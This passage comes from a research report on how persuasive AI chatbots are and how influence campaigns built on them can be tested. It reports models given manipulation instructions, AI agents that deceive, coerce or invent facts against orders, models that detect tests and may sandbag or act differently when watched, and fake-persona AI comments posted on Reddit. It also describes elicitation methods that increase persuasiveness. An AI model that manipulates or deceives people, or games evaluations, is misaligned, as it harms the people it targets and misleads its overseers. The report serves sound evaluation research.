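GPT-5 comes first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The standard errors are large, from 2.3 to 5.4 points, but GPT-4.1 also did markedly worse with the information prompt in the first experiment. A propagandist would choose whichever prompt worked best for each model, and on that basis Claude and GPT-5 are level. An average over the two prompts that the researchers happened to pick does not measure how persuasive each model is with its best prompt.

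Researchers who want a general ranking of models need to test more issues as well as more people, because adding participants would remove only some of the uncertainty. Claude's standard error was 1.4 points on the minimum wage but 5.1 when Chen and colleagues averaged across issues and sides, because the effects varied so much between them. All four models, for example, moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. This variation partly cancels out when two models argue the same cases, but results from only two issues are weak evidence of how the models would compare on a third.

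The chatbots' advantage over human campaigning may come partly from having more time with participants. On immigrants' tuition, the chatbots in the first experiment raised support by 20.3 points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, but the median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left participants looking at a blank page, so the human figure came from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the samples.

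### What manipulation adds

None of this separates good arguments from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do so with Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups talked to the model, which had a hidden goal in both cases, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative cues with one group and not to deceive or invent facts with the other. An automated judge then checked the policy conversations for eight kinds of cue, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency.

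The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't. Among people who started out on the other side of a policy question, 174 of the 553 who saw the cards changed sides, or 31%. After talking to the model without manipulation instructions, 232 of 508 did, or 46%. Akbulut and colleagues report this as an odds ratio, which divides the odds of changing sides in one group by the odds in the other:

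(232 / 276) / (174 / 379) = 1.83

With instructions to manipulate, the odds ratio was 2.10, equivalent to about 49% of people changing sides. The number of cues more than tripled, but the share of people changing sides rose by about three percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. In finance, however, the instructions made people significantly more likely to commit further to an investment they already preferred, and in health they significantly increased the number who switched to the other supplement.

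The comparison between these two groups is the best evidence in the study about what manipulation contributes. Belief change alone can't show this, because an honest argument in the same conversation may have changed the person's mind. The correlations for individual cues are also inconclusive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on an out-group and doubts about other sources of information were associated with more. But a model might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, which would make the cue look counterproductive even if it helped.

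The cue counts are uncertain. The judge was right on 94.8% of a set of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a set with many borderline cases. Simulated participants are cheaper than real ones but a poor substitute here, because a researcher who used them would report at least twice as much manipulation. In conversations with simulated participants, the share of replies with a cue rose to 64.5% with manipulation instructions and 22.3% without.

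Results from one country may not carry over to another. In 22 of 24 comparisons by Akbulut and colleagues, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States. In their study, the model did the manipulating itself in a private chat. They didn't test it as a tool for writing material that someone else would spread, which is a large part of information warfare.

### Expert humans, real money and the months afterwards

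Comparing an AI with a skilled human on the same task makes it easier to judge whether a shift of several points is large. Hackenburg and colleagues ran such comparisons between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals and were then paired live with a human or an AI, without learning which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary panel members to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which issues everyone would use, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

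The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than the ordinary panel members did, 5.6 further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than the debaters. After two four-hour coaching sessions on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The experiment therefore partly measures the effect of the chat format, which lets the AI send far more text.

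People give up nothing when they answer on a scale, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group that had a non-political chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

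This is stronger evidence about behaviour than the evidence from the DeepMind study. In that study, participants could donate part of a bonus to an invented civic group, and the model's effect on donations was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two results don't conflict, because Claude had instructions to ask for money for a well-known charity, while Gemini argued about a policy and the donation came afterwards. But £1 is a small sum, and many people already approve of giving to children in need, so the Claude result is weak evidence about whether a model could change someone's vote.

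In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their attitudes five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A study that stops at the end of the chat, as Chen and colleagues' did, can't show whether a change in opinion lasts. Still, an effect of 1.9 points remained months after a single conversation, and these experiments didn't test repeated conversations.

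### Errors that come with a hosted model

Researchers who test a hosted model risk having it change partway through their study. Developers update models under the same name, sometimes unannounced, and retire old ones, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the versioning problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

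How much a model update distorts a persuasion experiment depends on the design. If an update halfway through raises a model's true effect from 10 points to 12, the researcher will report about 11, which describes neither version. The comparison with the control group is still fair if both groups ran at the same time. Testing one developer's model in spring and another's in autumn is much worse, because researchers can mistake the effect of an update for a difference between developers. They can reduce the risk by randomising people among all the models over the same days and recording the exact version and dates. They can also include an open-weight model that they run themselves, so that one group's model stays the same throughout.

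Michaelov and colleagues' second concern is what they call the credit assignment problem. An API customer talks to a whole system, which may include hidden instructions, filters and undisclosed settings for how the model picks its words. A hidden instruction to mention both sides will lower a model's persuasion score without changing its weights. Grok's last place in Chen and colleagues' ranking could reflect a less persuasive model or the system around it, and researchers can't tell which from the conversations. As with refusals, this matters more for judging what someone could do with stolen weights than for judging the product on sale.

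The API also doesn't show the probabilities of the words a model didn't choose. A researcher therefore can't see how close the model came to making a threat or a false promise, and has to count how often it makes one over many conversations. This hinders the study of manipulative cues more than the study of persuasion, which mainly measures people.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models can be compared reliably only in principle, because developers don't provide the fixed versions and disclosure this would require. That is a little too strict for these experiments. A randomised comparison of models run side by side is good evidence about the products on sale that month, even if nobody can explain the result or assume it holds for the next version. Michaelov and colleagues also accept that a closed model can be used to show that something is possible, including that a system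 can produce a given effect in a human participant. By that standard, Claude's success in raising donations is a secure finding, while the claim that Claude models in general out-persuade Grok is less secure.

Usage terms also limit what outside researchers can measure. A developer that bans manipulation or covert political persuasion may make no exception for research, and an account ban could end an experiment before it has enough participants. The experimental conditions most relevant to an influence operation are also the most likely to break these terms, so outsiders may end up with good data on open arguments about the minimum wage and very little on deceptive ones. Google DeepMind didn't face this obstacle when it instructed its own model to manipulate people, under the supervision of an internal ethics board.

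Finally, the model may recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family scored highest. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

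If they do act on it, the experiment could overstate or understate how persuasive they are. Li and colleagues point out that a model might deliberately underperform on a test of ability, behave well because someone is watching, or behave badly because it expects no real consequences. A persuasion experiment probably contains fewer clues that it is a test than an ordinary benchmark does, since real people write half of the conversation. But a chatbot doesn't normally encounter hundreds of strangers who all want to discuss the same policy under the same instructions.

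*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often. It also reports that six models' internal computations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, whether or not their outputs mentioned testing. An API customer can look for such remarks in the text but can't inspect the computations, so the absence of remarks doesn't establish that the model treated the experiment as real use.

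### From a paid chat to a feed

Participants in these studies agreed to take part for pay and had nothing else to do during the conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, a voter may look at a political post for two seconds before scrolling past, and she can mute the account.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Averaged over everyone who sees a campaign, the effect is roughly

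average effect = (share who engage) × (effect on those who engage)

If one in 200 people who see an invitation to chat has a full conversation, and those conversations have the immediate effect of 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average effect across everyone who saw the invitation is about 0.06 points. By the sample-size formula, a field experiment would need about three million people per group to detect it. Months later, with the effect on each person who had a conversation down to 1.9 points, the average would be about 0.01 points. Such small averages are one reason the effects of real campaigns are so hard to establish.

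The multiplication can also understate influence. Hundreds of millions of people choose to talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If someone gained control of a popular chatbot, the share of people who engage could be high, and the experiments would match that situation much more closely. An average also doesn't show whether the effect is concentrated in a few people, which matters because an operation that wants fifty people at a protest doesn't need to persuade a whole population.

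However, the evidence is thin for posts in a feed. The AI's lead over the debaters depended on long replies in quick succession, and a feed has little room for those. An operator who floods a platform with short comments benefits mainly from the volume. Hackenburg and colleagues note that differences in how many people see a message tend to be far larger than differences in how persuasive it is.

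## How much can training and prompting add to a model's persuasiveness?

A persuasion score describes a model in the configuration that the experimenters chose. The firm behind the pipeline campaign would look for a more persuasive configuration. It could try many instructions and keep the ones that work, or train a model on conversations that have already changed people's minds. To learn what the model could add to such a campaign, a researcher has to make a similar effort, called elicitation.

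### Why a default score is a lower bound

Let P(x) be the average attitude change that a model produces in configuration x, which covers the prompt, any further training and any software around the model. A researcher who tests only the default configuration, x₀, measures P(x₀). A determined actor can choose from a whole set of configurations, A, and gets

max P(x) over all x in A ≥ P(x₀)

The inequality holds because A includes the default, so the actor can always use it. The default score is therefore only a lower bound on what the actor could achieve.

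The effect a researcher gets from a model is a lower bound on what an actor could get, but only with the same kind of people in the same setting. A score from chats with paid participants is not a lower bound on the effect of posts in a feed. The lower bound is also the true effect, which the researcher can only estimate. If she tries twenty prompts on small samples and reports the best result, luck will inflate it, possibly above anything an actor could get.

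*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured how much several kinds of elicitation add to a model's persuasiveness. Hackenburg also led the 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers, but this earlier study mostly compared AI models with each other.

### Three experiments on 707 issues

Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The study used the standard design, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It had 42,357 participants, and the often-quoted total of 76,977 includes some of them more than once.

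The first experiment compared 13 models, from one with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 with 405 billion and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also collected thousands more conversations with GPT-4o to use as training data. In the second experiment, they trained two open-weight Llama models to persuade and tried part of the method on three hosted models. The third compared four hosted models, including two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart. In all three experiments, the model received one of eight prompts at random, and some models also received personal information about the participant.

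### Two ways to train for persuasion

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the desired output. The researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment to adjust the Llama models' weights, making similar replies more likely.

Reward modelling uses a second model to score the first model's replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a conversation would move a participant's view, using 56,283 conversations whose effect they already knew. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This kind of reward modelling does not change the persuading model's weights.

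Across the two Llama models, reward modelling added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the hosted models, reward modelling added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8.

Some statistics help explain the difference. If the drafts vary in persuasiveness with standard deviation σ, and the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with their true persuasiveness, then choosing the top-scoring draft of 12 gains roughly

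1.63 × ρ × σ

for that reply, assuming that both follow a normal distribution. When the drafts are nearly alike, σ is small and even a perfect judge has little to choose between. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this happened with the hosted models, whose developers had already trained them to answer more consistently.

### From percentages to points

The best-known results are that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Both are relative gains, so their size in points depends on the baseline:

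gain in points = baseline effect × relative gain

The 51% matches the result for the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters. Without training for persuasion, that model moved people by 5.93 points. With a reward model, it moved them by 8.97 points, about 51% more. If a group of voters rated the pipeline at 60 on average, the ordinary model would bring them down to about 54 and the version with a reward model to about 51. The 51% is the relative increase in the effect, not the share of people who changed their minds or the number of points anyone moved.

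Applying the 51% to a different model would be a mistake. For a hosted model with a baseline of 9.8, it would predict a gain of 5 points, about eight times what the researchers measured. The table lists each gain in points on the 100-point scale, along with its baseline.

| Change | Baseline effect | Added | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, smaller Llama | 5.93 | 3.04 | 51% |
| Reward model, both Llama models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
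| Reward model, hosted models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.34 | 2.26 | 27% |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.62 | 3.15 | 37% |

The basic prompt was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the information prompt called for a focus on facts and evidence. Some of the other prompts reduced persuasiveness. When models were instructed to draw out the person's own views before arguing, a technique that human canvassers use, the effect was 1.5 points smaller than with the basic prompt. The technique may still work well for people, perhaps because they come across as more empathetic. A researcher who tried only that prompt would have made some effort at elicitation but got a worse estimate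 than with the basic prompt.

Personalisation added no more than a point to persuasiveness, whether the researchers gave models only the participant's initial rating and reasons or also details such as age, education and party. Data on individual voters would probably help the pipeline firm more in deciding whom to approach than in wording its arguments.

To estimate how persuasive these methods could be together, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose conditions it predicted would be most persuasive. The model made each prediction without using that conversation's result, which guards against selecting conversations that were persuasive by chance. The selected conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. A researcher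 who tested one typical configuration would therefore have missed about 6.5 points available from the same models and methods.

The researchers measured these gains immediately after the conversations. They also had some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, which moved them by 6.1 points, compared with 8.8 for a conversation. A month later the effects were 3.0 and 3.2 points, so nearly all of the conversation's advantage had gone. The experiments don't show whether the gains from better prompts or a reward model would last longer than that advantage did.

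### How level are the small models?

With a reward model, the smaller Llama had an effect of 8.97 points, compared with 8.55 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a difference well within the margin of error. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which took about 50 times as much computing power to train, scored 7.64 without a reward model. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg concludes that fine-tuning can make tiny, publicly available models as persuasive as the largest proprietary ones.

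This matters for information warfare because anyone can run a model of that size on modest hardware, away from any developer's safeguards. But fine-tuning the small model brought it only to 6.72 points. Most of the gain came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, so the combination that matched a large proprietary model also relied on one. An open-weight reward model might provide the same benefit, but the experiments didn't test one.

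The August 2024 GPT-4o was also not a very demanding comparison. GPT-3.5, a much older model, scored 8.38 in the same experiment, while GPT-4.5 scored 11.44. The small model had caught up with some hosted models but was still 2.5 points behind the best one tested.

### More claims, more false ones

Because the information prompt succeeded, the researchers counted how many checkable factual claims the models made, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of attitude change. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

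The evidence that facts themselves persuade people is suggestive, but weaker than those percentages imply. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's length, tone or structure. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The reward modelling results also fit the explanation poorly. Reward modelling added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the judge must have been selecting for something else as well.

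A second AI model with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did, but this share tended to be lower in the most persuasive conditions. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the others. That version of GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

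The researchers found no evidence that falsehoods are more persuasive. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information didn't increase persuasion, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that models make more mistakes when they have to produce many facts quickly. For an operator who doesn't care about accuracy, the errors may not matter until someone checks them.

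### Scale, post-training and the 2026 benchmark

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains in persuasion will come more from post-training and prompting than from larger models. Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in March 2026, seem to suggest otherwise. They write that the frontier models of late 2025 have "reshaped the conversation" and find that such models outperform campaign advertisements. A reader could conclude that general progress in AI made chatbots more persuasive, without special training in persuasion.

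| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 19, open-weight and hosted, up to spring 2025 | 7, all hosted, up to late 2025 |
| People and issues | British adults, 707 positions | Americans, two issues |
| Baseline | No persuasive conversation | An unrelated video or a blank page |
| Measure | Average rating from 0 to 100 | Share of people who support a policy |
| What varied | Size, post-training, prompt, personal information | Model and prompt, with campaign videos for comparison |

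The two sets of results are compatible. The effects are on different scales and can't be compared directly, and the studies address different questions. Chen and colleagues compare finished products with campaign material. A finished product combines size, data and post-training in proportions that only its developer knows, so a higher score for a newer model doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

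General progress also includes post-training. The largest gain that Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to post-training was between the two versions of GPT-4o, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to make the later version more persuasive. The gain was 3.15 points when both models ran as sold, or 3.50 when the researchers included the versions with a reward model. If later models improved in the same way, we would expect results like Chen and colleagues'. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, so there has been progress across generations, but that comparison can't separate the causes of the progress either.

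Whether post-training matters more than scale also depends on which gains one compares. Size clearly mattered among the open-weight models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. In the first experiment, the smallest moved people by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points on average, or 1.59 when the researchers included the hosted models. The 3.50-point gain for post-training comes from one pair of models with an unusually large gap. Adding a reward model to a hosted model added only 0.63 points on average, less than the 1.59 points from a tenfold increase in computing power.

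Among hosted models alone, the link between size and persuasiveness was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Grok-3 was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, although by outside estimates it took about 12 times as much computing power to train. These sizes are guesses because developers don't publish the figures. The assumption that the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in post-training is also an outside judgment about a closed product.

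The information prompt was the best of eight in the 2025 experiments, but Chen and colleagues found that it made GPT-5 much less persuasive than a plain instruction did, though the margins of error were large. A prompt that works well on one model may work poorly on its successor, so researchers have to repeat the elicitation for each new model.

### Which levers work through an API?

Outside researchers, like any customer, can change the prompt, and in the 2025 data a better prompt added more to hosted models' persuasiveness than a reward model did. But finding the best prompt takes many participants. The information prompt beat the runner-up by 0.92 points. A researcher would need about 5,200 people per prompt to detect a gap of that size reliably, using the sample-size formula for persuasion experiments with a standard deviation of 28 and the same adjustment for earlier answers. Testing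 eight prompts would take roughly 42,000 conversations for a single model. A smaller study can still rule out the bad prompts, and its best result, confirmed on new participants, is a better lower bound on the model's persuasiveness than the default prompt's score.

Researchers can also use the prompt for personalisation if they have the data and the participants' consent. They can vary model scale only by choosing among the models on sale.

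Reward modelling can use drafts from an ordinary API, but training the model that judges them requires more than ordinary access. Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and 56,283 conversations with known outcomes. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, paying participants for that many conversations would cost about £100,000. That is a lot for a university group but little for a government, so an outside team may well do less elicitation than the operators it is worried about.

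Supervised fine-tuning changes the persuading model itself, so it requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service that offers that model. Hackenburg and colleagues applied it only to the open-weight models. API customers have no access to the developer's own post-training and see its effects only when a new version arrives, perhaps under the old name. A researcher who tested GPT-4o in August 2024 and relied on the result the following spring would have underestimated the model's persuasiveness by about a quarter.

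Even full access wouldn't have established an upper limit on how persuasive a model can become. Hackenburg and colleagues call their reward-modelling gain a likely lower bound, because the judge chose only among replies to the same prompt. Some theories of communication hold that there are hard limits to how far people can be persuaded, but these experiments don't show where any such limits lie.

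An outside team can test every kind of training on an open-weight model, but it can't assume that a hosted model would respond the same way. The same reward-modelling method increased the smaller Llama's persuasive effect by 51% and the hosted models' by 6%. A developer's next round of post-training could widen that difference or reverse it.

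## Can a whole campaign be tested safely?

Even with good elicitation, a persuasion score measures the effect of only one message or conversation. The firm behind the pipeline campaign also has to keep two hundred accounts going for months, decide which account posts what and when, and change its message if voters ignore it. To find out whether a model could do all this, a researcher has to test it over a whole campaign, either on a simulated platform or on real people.

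### What a single message leaves out

A post in which a farmer worries that a pipeline could damage his well is harmless by itself. If one firm controls forty accounts that post similar worries in the same week, readers may conclude that the whole district opposes the pipeline. Rating each post separately would miss the deception, which lies in the coordination and the false identities. Meta removes such networks for coordinating false identities, whatever they post, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

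Scores on single tasks can overstate or understate how useful a model would be in a whole campaign. If a campaign depends on 20 steps in a row and an unsupervised model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole sequence only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But a campaign can also succeed despite a lot of bad writing, in which case low scores understate the model's usefulness. If only one comment in ten finds an audience, an operator who can generate text cheaply can post ten times as many.

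Real campaigns are hard for outsiders to study because platforms restrict access to the data, and signs of coordination may become clear only after the campaign is over. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives these problems as a reason to simulate campaigns instead.

### A campaign among 10,000 simulated civilians

IO Factory is a simulated social network with accounts, followers, feeds, comments and likes. Language models play everyone on it. Civilians are ordinary users, each with a persona and a place in the network. Operators post from public accounts and receive private guidance from a manager, which never posts but reads summaries of the campaign's progress. The campaign moves through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results, and it can return to an earlier phase if it has missed its goal.

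Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for every attitude under study, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as a judge rates it, and a fixed rule turns the rating into a change of attitude:

change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is a weight for that civilian. The factor r discounts posts she has already seen, λ is how fast the attitude can change, d is the direction the post pushes, and γ is the judge's confidence. With invented values, a post attacking public institutions might give 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.016, which would lower a score of 5 to 4.984.

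Civilians' attitudes drift even without a campaign, so the researchers ran each simulated population twice, once with the operators and manager and once without. They call the difference between the two changes in attitude the directional lift, which is positive when it is in the direction the campaign intended. The main experiments used 13 pairs of runs, with 10,000 civilians in each run and 1,000 operators in the runs with a campaign. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to reduce trust in public institutions.

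| Campaign goal | Directional lift (0–10 scale) | Encounters processed | Share that changed a score | Topic's final share of civilians' own posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | about 495,000 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | about 495,000 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | about 597,000 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three lifts are statistically significant, but this only means that the result recurs when the simulation runs again from a different random starting point. It isn't evidence that people would respond the same way, because all 13 pairs use the same model, judge and rule.

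The size of the lift depends heavily on numbers that the researchers chose. Doubling λ would double each change and roughly double the lift. The direction of the lift isn't very informative either, because as long as trust and the other weights are positive, the rule can only move a civilian towards what a post argues or leave her where she was. A real reader may become more opposed to it. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

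The simulation is more useful for studying how a campaign changes attitudes. A researcher can trace a change to the posts that caused it and see when it happened. In the campaign against public institutions, most of the change came while operators were amplifying their material, but in the other campaign it came earlier, when they first published it. The two topics in that other campaign, Russia and insects, had almost the same lift, although civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often. Counting how often civilians wrote about a topic would therefore have been a poor measure of attitude change, at least for this group.

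The experiments also show that a model can take a campaign through all ten phases, and a larger run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. This is weaker evidence of autonomy than it sounds, because the surrounding software decided which actions each phase allowed, rejected invalid ones, and could force the campaign into the next phase after a set time.

Olejnik and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, which they could run without a developer's filters or account bans. A team using an API might not get past the first step, since the fully trained models refused in Anthropic's simulated campaign test. But the Gemma results don't show how well a stronger hosted model would run the campaign. Preliminary runs with other open-weight models suggest that even the campaign's storylines may vary between models.

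### When the target is another model

Researchers can use hosted models in smaller simulations if the models don't refuse their roles. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) puts pairs of AI agents in five workplace scenarios where one agent, the influencer, tries to change what the other, the target, does. In three scenarios, the target should reject the influencer's request under a written policy. These requests concern a plan for handling personal data, code with a security flaw, and a research report that departs from its agreed method. In the fourth scenario, the agents negotiate a meeting time. In the fifth, they work together on research, and the influencer tries to steer it in an unproductive direction.

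The researchers instructed the influencer to use persuasion, deception or coercion, which means threatening and imposing penalties, and compared the outcomes with those of runs without such an instruction. They tested only persuasion in the research scenario. They ran the other four scenarios 100 times for each combination of model pairing, scenario variant and condition, which produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts.

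The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the approval rate across the three scenarios with a written policy. The last column covers only runs in which the influencer tried the tactic and kept to its instructions.

| Instruction | All runs | Runs with a valid attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The gap for coercion is mostly due to refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs, which lowered the average for all runs without showing how effective its threats would have been. Smith and colleagues therefore caution that the figures for all runs reflect willingness as well as capability. The 100 campaign articles have the same problem.

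Dropping the refusals creates a different bias, because the runs in which a model agrees to make threats may be unusual in other ways. To avoid this, the researchers also divided the effect of the instruction by the share of runs in which it led to an attempt. If an instruction raises approval by 6 points and leads to an attempt in 60% of runs, the effect per attempt is 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. For coercion, this method gives 9.5 points, or about 6 after correcting for effects the instruction had without an attempt, so the 15.0 in the table is probably too high. All the effects are also partly due to the influencer being able to keep trying after a rejection, since the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

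The influencers didn't stick to the tactic they were given. Their instructions for persuasion forbade fabrication, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts from the three policy scenarios contained a false claim. Leaving those runs out barely changes the average effect. Threats nearly always came with arguments, and the targets never gave a threat as their reason for approving. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these scenarios but won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its coercion runs.

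The result also depended on which model played the target. When the agents negotiated a meeting, an instruction to persuade left the influencer worse off in five of six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. Claude tended to offer a compromise, the influencer held out for its preferred time, and they often failed to agree. With the other two targets, the same instruction helped in seven of twelve pairings. If a tactic's success depends this much on the target model, a researcher who simulates a referendum could change the result by choosing a different model to play the voters.

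### Do simulated audiences behave like people?

A simulated audience would have to match a real one in the opinions people start with, how far a message moves them, who resists, how quickly the effect fades, and what people post and share. It could match in one of these respects and fail badly in another.

For persuasion, a researcher could give simulated people the same conversations as the participants in a published experiment and compare the changes in attitude. Olejnik and colleagues leave this kind of calibration to future work, but existing evidence suggests the results would differ. Their rule has no term for forgetting, so a simulated civilian keeps her new attitude until another post changes it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people, most of the effect had faded some months later. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, models also used more manipulative cues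 with simulated participants than with real ones.

Researchers have checked online activity more closely. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simulates part of Telegram, a messaging platform on which channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's posts. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from March to August 2025 from 195 public channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. Each simulated channel took its language, topics, posting rhythm and forwarding habits from a real one. The researchers fitted the simulation to the first three months and tested it on the next three, which included the June war between Israel and Iran.

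The simulation reacted to the war without being prompted to. Its daily activity correlated at 0.86 with the real channels' activity, compared with 0.64 for a statistical baseline. But correlation ignores scale, so a simulation with half the real number of posts every day could still score a perfect 1. This one underestimated the surge caused by the war, when real posts about the conflict reached 10,201 in one day, about ten times the usual number. It also produced too much content about the conflict and forwarded posts too widely.

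Posts in the simulated channels were also too similar to one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns written by a language model in both the real messages and the simulation, then tried to find them with software that looks for coordination. Among the real messages, a method that compares the meaning of posts across languages found the loud campaigns but missed the quiet ones. In the simulation, every method failed because the background posts were about 40 times more similar in meaning than real ones. A researcher who used only the simulation might conclude that the campaigns were undetectable on Telegram, when they were hard to find partly because the surrounding posts also read like a language model's writing.

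Planting a campaign in archived messages is a good test because no member of the public sees the planted posts and the researcher knows exactly which posts belong to the campaign. However, it can measure only how easy the campaign is to detect, because the people who wrote the archived messages can't answer the planted ones or change their minds. The Telegram simulation can't measure those responses either, because it models channels and has no data on what their subscribers believe.

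### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A live test has a real audience, but the people in it may not know they are taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to software developer Simon Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the number of comments at more than 1,700.

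The accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that the models also tailored arguments to people's Reddit histories.

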